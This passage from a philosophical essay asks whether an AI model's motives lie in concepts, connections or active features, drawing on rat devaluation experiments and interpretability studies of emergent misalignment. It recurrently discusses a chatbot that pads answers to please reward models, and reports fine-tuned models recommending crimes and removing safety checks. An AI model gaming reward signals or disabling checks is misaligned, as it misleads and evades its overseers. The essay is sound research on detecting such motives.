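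Pober thinks Arpaly and Schroeder identified desires with the wrong state. The reward system calculates both received and expected reward, and learns from the difference. Pober's character Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child, buys one, salivates as he unwraps it, and finds it far too sweet. Because the bar was not rewarding, the original theory implies that Homer did not want it, which seems wrong. Pober's revised theory identifies desires with expected reward, mainly because a desire has to cause action before its object arrives, and received reward comes too late for that.

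In a 1992 experiment by Schultz and colleagues, monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. Early in training, their dopamine systems, which Pober takes to carry the learning signal, responded when the juice arrived. Later they responded to the light instead. On Pober's theory, a monkey's desire for juice is a lasting readiness of the reward system to respond in this way to signs of juice. That readiness comes from a learned association between the sign and the juice, so desire on Pober's account is much closer to a connection than it is on Dretske's.

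### Byrnes's thought assessors

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a model of motivation that fits the connection view better still. It describes the brain and a possible future AI that works in a similar way. A thought, such as a plan to eat a slice of cake, combines concepts from a learned model of the world. Learned predictors called thought assessors take the active concepts as input and estimate things like how sweet a taste to expect. A simpler, mostly innate part of the brain, which Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem, combines these estimates into a single valuation. The brain tends to keep and act on thoughts with a high valuation and drop those with a low one.

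For one concept and one assessor, a simplified version of this is

pull = x × k × g,

where x is the activity of the concept, k is the learned strength of its connection to the assessor, and g is the weight that the Steering Subsystem gives to that assessor. With invented numbers, the thought of cake might have x = 1, k = 2 and g = 1, which gives a pull of 2. Byrnes observes that nausea makes even the idea of cake slightly unpleasant. If nausea changed g to −0.5, the pull would become −1. The person would still know exactly what cake is, because neither the concept nor its activity has changed.

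Learning can change k in a similar way. Roughly, when a reward arrives, the connection from whatever thought is active to the assessor becomes stronger. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is confident that it would cause very intense feelings but finds the thought of taking it mostly neutral. Reading neuroscience papers about cocaine has little effect on the assessors, but taking the drug would change them a lot. The chatbot that can describe what reward models score highly, but doesn't pad its own answers, is in much the same position.

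Byrnes's model is only partly a connection view, because the way a person thinks about an action affects how attractive it is. "I'm going to the gym" may be less attractive than "I'm going to the gym to get ripped", even though the trip is the same. The two thoughts differ partly in which concepts are active. Byrnes's model also separates concepts from valuations by design, whereas a standard language model has no separate set of assessors, and training can adjust its concepts and their connections at the same time. Byrnes therefore shows how a concept could keep its content while becoming more or less attractive, but experiments are needed to establish whether this happens in language models.

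### Is what makes the difference the motive?

The connections can make the difference between two systems without being the whole of what motivates either one. The third premise looks almost true by definition because, if a motive is whatever makes a system tend to bring something about, and two systems differ only in their connections, the motive seems to be in the connections. But suppose two bicycles are identical except that one has no chain. Only the one with the chain moves when you pedal. It doesn't follow that the power to move is located in the chain, since the chain can't carry anyone without pedals and wheels.

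What makes the difference also depends on what we compare. Suppose a chatbot has a concept with an activation of 1 and a connection of strength 2 from that concept to padding, so it produces 2 units of padding. A chatbot with the same concept but no connection produces 0 units, so in this comparison the connection makes the difference. A chatbot with the same connection that never developed the concept also produces 0 units, because nothing activates the connection, so in this comparison the concept makes the difference. If we applied the third premise to both comparisons, we would have to locate the same motive in two places.

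The claim that a motive is a connection differs from the claim that it is a concept together with the connections that give it influence. The argument supports the second claim better, because a motive has an aim as well as a strength. One chatbot might pad its answers because reward models score long answers higher, and another because long answers reassure anxious students. The connections to "write at length" could be equally strong in both, but the motives are different, and we need the concepts to tell them apart. Byrnes makes the related point that people can find an unfamiliar pattern rewarding when they come across it, but cannot want it in advance if they have no concept of it.

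Schroeder's theory of desire contains both versions. Neil the Ethical Werewolf (2005), a philosophy blogger, quotes Schroeder's definition of a desire as "a representational capacity contributing to a reward or punishment signal", which identifies the desire with the connected concept. But Pober also quotes Schroeder as saying that to desire something is to be organised so that representations of it, if they occur, will help to produce reward signals. That sounds more like the connection itself. Pober does not take a side, but suggests that a desire might get its content by being like a keyhole, whose shape determines which key will fit even when no key is in it.

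The best defence of the claim that motivation lies in the downstream connections alone is that a full description of a connection already specifies which feature it responds to, because the connection reads from a particular direction in the network's activations. But that direction represents what reward models score highly only because of what activates it, which depends on the network upstream. If training changed those upstream weights so that questions about cooking activated the same direction instead, the connection would be unchanged but would no longer have anything to do with getting high scores from reward models.

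The weaker claim is enough for comparing a model before and after training. If the concept was already there, became active on the same inputs and kept its meaning, then training added the connection. Both claims have the same engineering consequences. Cutting the connection would stop the padding, and the chatbot could still tell a user what reward models score highly. Deleting the concept would also stop the padding, but the chatbot would lose that knowledge.

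## The view that a motive is an active feature

The main alternative to the connection view is that a motive is an active feature, which training can switch on without changing anything downstream of it.

The case for this view starts from how we identify motives in people. Suppose Nora has cancelled her holiday, started selling her furniture and stopped returning a friend's calls about a shared bill. A worry about money would explain all three, and we would be more confident of that explanation if all three stopped when she paid off a debt. Similarly, we would have good reason to call a feature a motive if activating it made a model pursue the same kind of thing across many unrelated tasks, and removing it stopped the pursuit. If each task depended on a separate connection, it would be a coincidence that all the behaviours appeared and disappeared together.

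### Persona features

OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on wrong answers makes a model behave badly more widely, comes close to meeting these conditions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied it in GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main chat models, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly incorrect or obviously incorrect answers. They then gave each copy 44 prompts on other subjects, and a grading model checked the replies for malicious intent and for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts.

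Training on incorrect answers in any of the areas produced misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. OpenAI reported that when a user asked for quick ways to make money, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers. They suspected that training was drawing on a representation the model already had, because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer.

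OpenAI researchers looked for a feature that causes misalignment, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They trained it on the pretrained model underlying GPT-4o, before chat training, because they expected the important features to have formed in pretraining. They then applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. For each of the top 1,000, they added the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations. They kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of replies incoherent. Subtracting these directions from the activations of the misaligned copies reduced their misalignment, although the researchers report that this worked better for the copy trained on insecure code than for the one trained on bad legal information.

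The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. The increase in its activity was enough to tell every misaligned copy from every aligned one. Several other features were active on sarcasm, including parodies of advice. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that such a character would give bad car advice. Activating the character makes the training answers more likely, along with everything else the character would say.

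The result also appears in models other than GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four openly available models before and after similar training. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

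The misalignment was also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took the copy trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it for 35 steps on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%. We would expect this if the original training had only switched a feature on, but it is weak evidence, because brief training could equally well weaken a connection.

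The quick recovery may also not be general. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) seemed to realign a Qwen model with only 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the quick recovery largely disappeared once they matched the lengths.

Even in OpenAI's experiments, no single feature reproduced the full pattern of bad behaviour in any fine-tuned copy. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a satire feature reduced its accuracy. If the view is right about these models, the motive is probably a group of active features.

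### Recognising harm and refusing

Some features seem closer to action than others. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from three chat models. Chat software marks the end of a user's request with a few formatting tokens. The researchers compared the models' activations at the last token of the request with those at the last formatting token.

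When the models wrongly refused harmless requests, their representations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmless requests. A few tokens later, the representations resembled those for harmful requests that the models had refused. The first position seemed to represent whether the request was harmful, and the second whether the model was going to refuse it.

Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction at the first position by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. They calculated a refusal direction at the second position from refused and accepted requests. The two directions were nearly unrelated in Llama 2, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular), but adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with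 the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, so the researchers could not show from refusals alone that the directions had different roles.

To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer for a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change this answer to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the request as harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

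The harmfulness direction is therefore more like a description of the request, while the refusal direction is more like a push towards refusing it. This supports the idea that some features are for acting rather than describing. But a feature is not a motive just because it is close to the output. The refusal direction favoured "No" even when "No" meant that the request was harmless, which suggests that it promotes words of refusal more than the aim of avoiding harm. The toxic persona feature is less closely tied to any particular word and affects a much wider range of behaviour.

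### What steering proves

Much of this evidence comes from steering, but a feature can be capable of causing a behaviour without causing it in ordinary use, as the American exceptionalism example showed. In the toy network, adding to c by hand produces padding whenever w is above zero, even if no real prompt ever activates c. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that steering may bypass the upstream computation that would normally activate a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a steering direction a "control handle", which need not be a variable the model itself uses.

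Steering can also push a feature far beyond any value it would normally take. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined a feature in Gemma 2 that tends to be active when a question is about something the model lacks information about. Earlier researchers had steered with it to make the model refuse to answer. Che and Li reproduced this effect, raising the refusal rate from 33% to 79%. When they set the feature at a single token to a value near the top of its natural range, the rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Setting it far outside that range at the same token raised the rate by 12 points.

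In the same test, setting a refusal direction to its average value on refused prompts raised the refusal rate by 29 points, so some features do have large effects at values that occur naturally. We cannot tell from OpenAI's steering results alone whether the toxic persona is one of them. Wang and colleagues limited the strength of steering by checking that replies stayed coherent, but replies might stay coherent even when the feature is outside its natural range. OpenAI says that steering with a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning.

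Subtracting a feature's direction is not conclusive either. Suppose y = 2c + 2s in the toy network, and take a prompt on which s is 1 and c is 0. The output is 2, all of it through the bypass. Subtracting 1 from c after the ReLU takes c to −1 and y to 0. The padding stops, although c was not causing it. Setting c to its ordinary value of zero would have left the padding unchanged. So when subtracting a feature makes a misaligned model behave well, the feature may have been causing the misalignment, or the subtraction may only have offset some other cause.

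A fairer test uses values from real prompts. Che and Li take two similar prompts, only one of which tends to produce the behaviour, and copy the feature's value from one to the other. Copying it into the prompt without the behaviour tests whether that value is enough to produce the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the model depends on the feature. The results can differ widely. For a direction in Llama 3.1 that distinguished familiar from unfamiliar subjects, the first test reproduced 89% of the difference in how often the model declined to answer, but the second removed only 7%. For a similar direction in Gemma 2, the figures were 27% and 61%.

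When removing a feature doesn't change behaviour, the result can also be misleading, because models often carry the same information in several places. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour known to accompany it. In Che and Li's refusal experiment, setting the direction to zero at one layer and token lowered refusals by 5 points, but removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

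### Did the connections have to change?

Defenders of the connection view can reply that the toxic persona feature affects behaviour only through its connections to the output, and that the refusal direction is closer to action only because of what it is connected to. This is correct, but the persona feature's connections to the output may have existed before the training under study. If they did, training changed only what switches the feature on, and the downstream connections cannot distinguish the misaligned model from the original.

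OpenAI's experiments give some reason to think that connections from the toxic persona feature to misaligned replies existed before fine-tuning. Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o produced such replies without any change to its weights, so there must have been some path from the feature to those replies, even if the model rarely used it. Wang and colleagues also measured the probability that the original model assigned to the answers in each training set. Activating the feature made the incorrect advice more probable in every area and nearly all the correct advice less probable. Training could therefore have made the incorrect advice more probable by activating the feature more, without altering anything downstream of it. Wang and colleagues say it remains unclear how fine-tuning activates the feature.

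Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) test the question more directly in *BLOCK-EM*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, on bad financial advice, after which about 40% of its replies to unrelated test prompts were misaligned. They had also identified 20 features at layer 20 that they could steer to increase or reduce misalignment. When they froze every layer after layer 20, so that training could not change the weights between these features and the output, misalignment still reached 38%.

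They then added a penalty for moving these features beyond their original values in the direction associated with misalignment. With the later layers still frozen, a strong penalty reduced misalignment from 38% to 3%, and the model still learned to give bad financial advice. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because their activations had changed a lot, worked less well or not at all. Attribution may be a better way to choose them. This is better evidence than steering that the features matter in ordinary use, because the penalty keeps them near their original values instead of forcing them to extreme ones.

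Freezing weights does not freeze every connection, because the earlier layers could still change the activations that attention depends on. But the experiment shows that emergent misalignment can appear without new weights downstream of the features.

Another worry is that the sparse autoencoder in OpenAI's study could only describe activations in terms of features from pretraining. It could show that old features had become more active, but it might have missed a new one. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) did not rely on a list of learned features. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical replies to read, presenting the speaker as reckless in one case and cautious in the other. Nadaf used the differences in activations to find a small set of directions, which were fixed before any misalignment training. Adding them to the original model produced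 misalignment in up to 45.4% of replies.

Nadaf also removed these directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. The result held when Nadaf left out the part of the directions that overlapped with the model's representation of its assistant role. However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn. The intervention may have prevented it from representing a bad adviser of any kind, which would make the lack of wider misalignment less surprising.

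Removing the directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. Training may have created other routes to the behaviour, or removal at that stage may be a weaker intervention, and Nadaf's experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Similar directions also appear in models fine-tuned separately, but *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether the same parts of each network contribute to the behaviour.

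### Is the active feature the motive?

If the downstream connections were there all along, it is awkward to call them the motive. That would mean the original GPT-4o had a villain's motives, when it seems more accurate to say that it could play a villain, as an actor can play Iago without wanting to ruin anyone.

But it is also awkward to call the active feature the motive. The toxic persona feature is active when GPT-4o processes a war criminal's words in a historical document, but reading them does not give the model the war criminal's aims. Fine-tuning made the feature more active when the assistant answered ordinary questions. In the toy network, this corresponds to raising v, the weight that activates the concept on every assistant turn. So the lasting change is in a connection, though one that leads into the feature rather than out of it. The feature's activity explains a particular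 reply, while the upstream connections explain why the model keeps giving replies like it.

The view also has difficulty with features that are active without affecting behaviour. When only 5% of the training examples contained bad code or health advice, Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became substantially more active, but the misalignment score stayed at zero. The model may have had a motive that was too weak to show, or the feature may have represented something about the training data without yet driving behaviour. A theory of motives is supposed to explain the difference between representing something and driving behaviour.

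It is also unclear whether a persona is the right kind of thing to be a motive. Most of the 44 test prompts asked for opinions or advice, so a bad reply could reveal a nasty character without showing that the model was trying to achieve anything. Steering with the toxic persona feature also made GPT-4o more likely to remove safety checks in test scenarios, which is some evidence that the feature affects more than talk. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, suggest that the idea of a persona may be more "high level and correlational than mechanistic". They found that a model's activations on a prompt before fine-tuning could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between prompts afterwards. A persona that was equally active on every prompt would not explain these differences, so a fuller account would have to include how each prompt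 interacts with the persona.

The effect of longer training is the hardest problem for identifying a motive with a particular feature. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty, even with the later layers frozen. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model eliminated the misalignment again, so the cause was at or before that layer. A new search found other features there that could steer the model towards misalignment, so the earlier layers had apparently learned to produce it without relying on the penalised features.

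If the model can behave the same way through a different set of features, its motive cannot be identical to the first set. Defenders of the active-feature view could say that the motive is whichever features currently have the right role. But a feature has that role only because of what activates it and what it affects, so the account has to include its connections.

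## The view that a fixed connection is a habit and not a motive

If a chatbot's concept of reward models connects only to the action of writing long answers, the chatbot will keep writing them even after reward models start to penalise length. Some philosophers would deny that this chatbot wants to please reward models, and psychologists have a standard experiment for distinguishing such a habit from pursuing a goal.

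### The chameleon's tongue

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett considers a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. We naturally say that the chameleon wants to eat the fly and thinks that this is the way to do it. Suppose we then discover that a single simple mechanism ties the tongue's movement to the fly's position. Bennett expects thoughtful people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" The mechanism already explains everything that the supposed wants and thoughts were meant to explain.

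Bennett's general rule is that we should explain behaviour by wants and beliefs only if they unify a set of cases that no single mechanical generalisation covers. This rules out explaining a thermostat that way, because "the switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70" covers everything it does. The rule does allow such an explanation for an animal that gets food by digging, swimming, leaping or keeping still, in response to many different sights and smells. Its movements have little in common except that each time the animal had evidence that the movement would get it food. Knowing this, we can predict that it will go after a rabbit somehow, even if we can't predict which muscles it will use.

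Christopher Peacocke objected that, on this rule, a creature with only one way of catching flies could never be trying to catch them. Bennett accepts this if one kind of stimulus always produces the movement, but not if the creature makes the movement in response to a wide variety of clues. So a chatbot that pads every answer isn't trying to score well, but one whose only method is padding might still be, if it pads whenever it has any kind of evidence that padding would score well.

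The rule is harder to apply to a chatbot with fifty separate connections, one for each quirk of reward models. No single mechanism covers its padding, flattery and odd spacing, and all they have in common is that reward models score them highly. Yet the chatbot could just have fifty habits. Bennett's rule excludes this case by also requiring that the system act as it does because it thinks this will get it what it wants. But listing what a chatbot does cannot show whether it meets that requirement. We would have to change what it believes about reward models and see whether its behaviour changes too.

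### Ward on triggers

The philosopher Zina Ward gives a more exact account in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (2026). Ward argues that a directive state, which shapes what a system does, represents something to be done only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours, and is otherwise a trigger.

When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle tends to contract. Describing the neuron as commanding the muscle to contract would add nothing to the causal explanation. By contrast, some states of the premotor cortex, a brain area involved in preparing movements, can each lead a monkey to grasp a slippery object or an awkwardly shaped one, using different fingers and starting from different hand positions. Saying that such a state represents grasping explains how the monkey reliably gets hold of things when the movements required keep changing.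 Ward argues that we should credit a state with content only when doing so explains something in this way.

Whether a state is a representation or only a trigger depends on what it could do. A premotor state that has always produced the same grasp is still a representation if it would have used other fingers after an injury. A long record of padded answers therefore can't show that a chatbot has only a trigger, because it may never have been in a situation where padding would fail to please.

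Ward considers the objection that we can divide behaviour so finely that every trigger counts as a representation. A motor neuron meets its muscle at many junctions, so it might seem to have many ways of making the muscle contract, and a heart that beats 80 times a minute might be doing something different from one that beats 90 times. Ward sketches two replies. The first is that the purpose of the explanation determines which differences count, but then whether something is a representation also depends on that purpose. The second is that two behaviours are distinct only if the system that uses the state treats them differently. Ward admits that this second reply needs more work and could be circular.

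This problem is serious for language models because no two padded answers are the same. A padded recipe has extra steps and a padded essay has extra caveats, so a connection from the concept of reward models to "write at length" might seem to work through thousands of behaviours. Ward's second reply gives a sensible result here. Later layers turn "write at length" into extra steps or caveats as the topic requires, so that feature may well represent length as something to bring about. But the concept of reward models only ever activates "write at length", so with respect to pleasing reward models it is only a trigger. The chatbot would have something like a motive to write long answers, but not a motive to please reward models.

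Some philosophers who treat representations as signals hold nearly the opposite view. They think that the more tightly a signal fixes what the receiver does, the more it is a command. Ward replies that they assume the signal is a representation and ask only what kind. If tight coupling were enough to make something a representation, the heart would be commanding the blood to distribute oxygen.

### Spoiling the reward

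Psychologists test for this kind of rigidity in animals with a method called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to work for a reward, make the reward unattractive, and see whether the animal keeps working. Adams and Dickinson developed the method with rats in the early 1980s, and *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes their experiments in detail.

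In a 1982 experiment, Adams trained rats to press a lever that delivered a reward at every press. Some rats earned 100 rewards and others 500. Adams then gave half of each group free rewards followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made them feel sick and develop an aversion to the reward. The other rats received a harmless injection without the free rewards. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

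Withholding the reward during the test is crucial, because otherwise a rat could learn during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. With the reward withheld, the rat could press less only by combining what it had already learned, that pressing produces the reward and that the reward is now bad.

After 100 rewards, the rats with the aversion pressed much less than the others, but after 500 they pressed about as much. When the lever began to deliver the reward again, all the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others, including those that had earned 500. So those rats did dislike the reward, but this had not affected their pressing until the reward returned. Nelson describes the pressing of the briefly trained rats as goal-directed and that of the rats trained for longer as a habit, in which the situation prompts the response.

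A related experiment changed the effect of the action instead of the value of the reward. In 1998, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to press two levers, then began to deliver sugar solution at random times. Pressing one lever delayed the solution. Rats that had earned 120 rewards on each lever learned to press that lever less, but rats that had earned 360 did not.

These experiments support the distinction between habits and goal-directed actions better than they support any simple rule about how habits form. Adams gave one group of rats most of their rewards without requiring a press, so they had as much exposure to the reward as a heavily trained group but much less practice at earning it. Their pressing was insensitive to devaluation too, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. When Colwill and Rescorla taught rats several actions for several rewards, the actions remained goal-directed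 even after long training.

The results for people are weaker. In the one influential demonstration, people pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos in either one session or six, and then ate one of the foods until they were tired of it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people, including attempts to repeat this result. *The evaluation of devaluation* suggests that some apparent habits in this research came from weak devaluation. Researchers can't force volunteers to eat until they are sick of a food, and someone who still wants the food has a reason to keep pressing the key.

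### Wanting salt for the first time

Even a motive that responds to the current value of a reward might consist of learned connections, if the animal has to learn that value from experience. An experiment in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) is a problem for that idea.

Experimenters put a metal lever into a rat's cage and then squirted a salt solution, about three times as salty as the sea, into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. The salt came whatever the rat did. A second lever was followed by sugar solution and a third by nothing. The 12 rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

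After at least 50 of these pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that mimic the effects of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it, although the solution had always tasted disgusting to them. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase. Once the rats' sodium levels had recovered, the attraction partly reversed.

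Robinson and Berridge explain this with a model in which the brain recalculates a cue's pull each time the cue appears. Leaving out rewards expected later, a simplified version is

pull = r + log κ,

where r is the learned value of the cue and κ represents the current state of the body. In the ordinary state κ is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the pull is just the learned value. With invented numbers, a cue with a learned value of −2 would have a pull of about 2.6 if sodium deficiency raised κ to 100. The increase has to be specific to salt, since the sugar lever did not become more attractive.

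The rats must have learned that the lever predicts a salty taste. But every value they had learned for the lever was negative, so those values alone could not explain their sudden attraction to it. Something unlearned, probably an innate response to sodium deficiency, made the memory of saltiness attractive. If we had looked for the motive only in what training had changed, we would have found an aversion.

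The salt-deprived rats are still poor models of intelligent pursuit, because nibbling a metal lever does not provide any salt. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes similar experiments in which rats short of sodium drank a sour or bitter liquid that experimenters had once mixed with salt, even when it no longer contained any. Robinson and Berridge also note that, in earlier studies, rats newly deprived of salt failed to perform actions that would have got them some until they had tasted it while deprived. A system can therefore respond immediately to a change in its needs and still be poor at choosing means, but the word "motive" tends to be used for both abilities without distinguishing them.

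### Schroeder's separation of desire from movement

Timothy Schroeder separates desire from habit in another way, by identifying desires with the parts of the mind that drive learning by reward. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Three Faces of Desire*, he rejects theories based on action mainly because habits and intentions also produce action, so the ability to move the body can't distinguish desires from them.

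Schroeder argues for the learning-based alternative from neuroscience. Desires usually lead to action, pleasure and certain patterns of attention, and Schroeder thinks that one brain structure, the dopamine-releasing reward system, causes all three. Because the system's output is a learning signal, Schroeder concludes that desire is essentially a matter of learning by reward and need not have these other effects.

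In this picture, representations of things in the world and of the body's condition send signals to dopamine cells, which then influence the selection of actions and help to form motor habits. The desire comes before the motor system in this sequence. This gives a plausible account of Adams's heavily trained rats, which kept pressing the lever even though the reward no longer encouraged pressing when it returned. By Schroeder's standard, they had stopped wanting the reward, and their pressing was left over from when they did want it.

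The theory is less convincing about salt. Schroeder treats appetites that come and go as means of satisfying permanent, unconscious desires to keep the body's levels of substances such as sugar and salt within certain limits. A rat short of sodium would then have no new basic desire, only a permanent desire for the right amount of salt that was no longer satisfied. This explains why the change needed no learning, but the review objects that a hungry child who reaches for a roll surely wants the roll for its own sake. The dopamine signal is also less specific to reward than the theory requires. The review notes that it responds to novelty and uncertainty as well, and that 14% of the relevant cells respond to unpleasant things such as pain.

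The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, of the theories of desire it covers, those based on learning have the least initial credibility, because nobody acquires the idea of desire by hearing about reward-based learning. Schroeder's learning-based theory also gives an odd result for a chatbot whose weights no longer change. Even if the chatbot found new ways to get high scores from reward models whenever their scoring changed, it would have no desire for those scores, unless what it picks up within a conversation counts as learning by reward. We would still want a word for whatever made it so persistent, and "motive", in the functional sense, is the obvious one. Schroeder's theory may therefore be right about human desire and still not tell us what to look for in a language model.

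### Connections that lead into planning

Defenders of the connection view can reply that fixed weights need not produce fixed behaviour. In the rigid chatbot, the concept of reward models connects directly to padding. In a flexible chatbot, the concept could instead connect to whatever compares possible answers, and the chatbot's beliefs would determine which answer the connection favours.

The toy network can show the difference. Let c be the activity of the concept and w the strength of its connection, and let b be 1 if the chatbot believes that reward models like long answers and −1 if it believes that they penalise them:

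habit: padding = w × c

goal: padding = w × c × b

With w = 2 and c = 1, both chatbots begin with 2 units of padding. When they learn that reward models now score long answers lower, the chatbot with the habit still adds 2 units, but the one with the goal moves to −2, an unusually short answer, although no weight has changed in either. If every way of writing has its own b, the same connection will also make the chatbot with the goal favour opening with a proverb once it learns that reward models score proverbs highly. In a transformer, attention could play roughly the role of b, as it did for the gate g in the earlier version of the toy network.

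Research on rats supports a version of this reply. Damage to one part of the brain's dorsal striatum prevents long training from making behaviour habitual, while damage to another part makes behaviour habitual when it would otherwise be goal-directed. Nelson also reports that temporarily inactivating a third area, the infralimbic cortex, made heavily trained rats sensitive to devaluation again. The rats had still known that pressing led to the reward, but something had stopped this knowledge from controlling their behaviour. Habits and goal-directed actions both depend on connections, and the infralimbic cortex affects which connections control the animal.

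Some evidence suggests that language models have the internal states that flexible pursuit would need. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to recover the position of an agent moving around a grid, the location of its goal and a planned sequence of several moves. However, a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it, so this result makes the reply plausible for language models but doesn't establish it.

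The reply succeeds against the claim that a motive could never consist of connections, but it requires giving up the idea that any strong connection from a concept to behaviour is a motive to bring about what the concept represents. To be a motive, the connection has to lead to something that takes account of the current state of the world. In practice, setting w to zero in the flexible chatbot would end every way of pleasing reward models at once, including ways it had not yet tried, whereas a safety team would have to find and cut all fifty connections in the chatbot with fifty habits.

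### A devaluation test for a chatbot

Researchers could test a trained chatbot much as Adams tested the rats, with the advantage that they can copy a chatbot exactly. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) recommend comparing a machine with an identical copy that has not gone through the history under study, because any difference between the two must come from that history. Researchers could also compare copies trained briefly with copies trained for longer, as Adams did with rats.

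To test the chatbot that pads, the experimenter would freeze its weights so that it could not learn from new rewards, and measure the length of its answers to ordinary questions. The next step would be to add a news report saying that reward models now penalise long answers, and measure the length again. This is closer to the experiment in which pressing a lever delayed the sugar, because the report changes what padding leads to, not what approval is worth. To devalue approval itself, the report could say that nobody uses reward models' scores any more. A third report could say that reward models now favour answers that open with a proverb.

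| What the chatbot learns | It wants approval for its own sake | It wants approval as a means to something else | It pads out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models penalise long answers | Padding stops | Padding stops | Padding continues |
| Nobody uses the scores | Padding continues | Padding stops | Padding continues |
| Reward models favour proverbs | Proverbs appear | Proverbs appear | No proverbs |

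The middle row shows that devaluing approval is not enough to distinguish a motive from a habit. A chatbot that valued approval for its own sake would keep padding even if no one used the scores, and so would one that padded out of habit. The other two reports distinguish these chatbots. The proverbs are the most informative of the three, because a chatbot with a fixed connection to padding has no reason to start using proverbs.

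A chatbot might also stop padding its answers when the scores become useless, but keep padding when reward models start giving long answers lower scores. This would suggest that it relies on a stored prediction of what padding leads to. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses one such system, the successor representation, which stores how often each action leads to each later state and combines this with the current value of those states. It responds at once when an outcome loses its value, so it could pass the usual devaluation test without planning. But if an action starts leading to a different state, the stored predictions are out of date until the system learns new ones.

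A failed test would mean little if the chatbot had not learned that reward models no longer favor padding. Adams checked that the rats disliked the reward by giving it to them again. The equivalent check is to ask the chatbot, in a separate conversation, which of two answers reward models would now prefer. If it answers correctly and still pads, it has learned about the change, but this does not affect how it writes.

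A pass could also mislead us. A chatbot might read "reward models penalise long answers" as a hint that the user wants short ones, and many chatbots would respond by shortening their answers. Experimenters should therefore give the same reports to the base model and to copies trained to pad their answers for some unrelated reason. If those copies also shorten their answers and start using proverbs, the result shows only that they follow hints. Schulz and Scheuber raise a similar concern, that language models have read a great deal about how people respond to events and may just produce the expected response.

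How the experimenter delivers the news may also affect the result. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people learned to fear a face by getting a shock after it, by watching someone else get a shock, or by being told that a shock would follow. All three groups showed the same fear response when they could see the face clearly. When the face appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the people who had only been told about the shock no longer responded. A chatbot might similarly ignore a news report but change its behaviour after training on unrelated tasks in which high scores from reward models earned it nothing. That would be evidence against a pure habit, provided the training included no long answers that could have weakened the habit directly.

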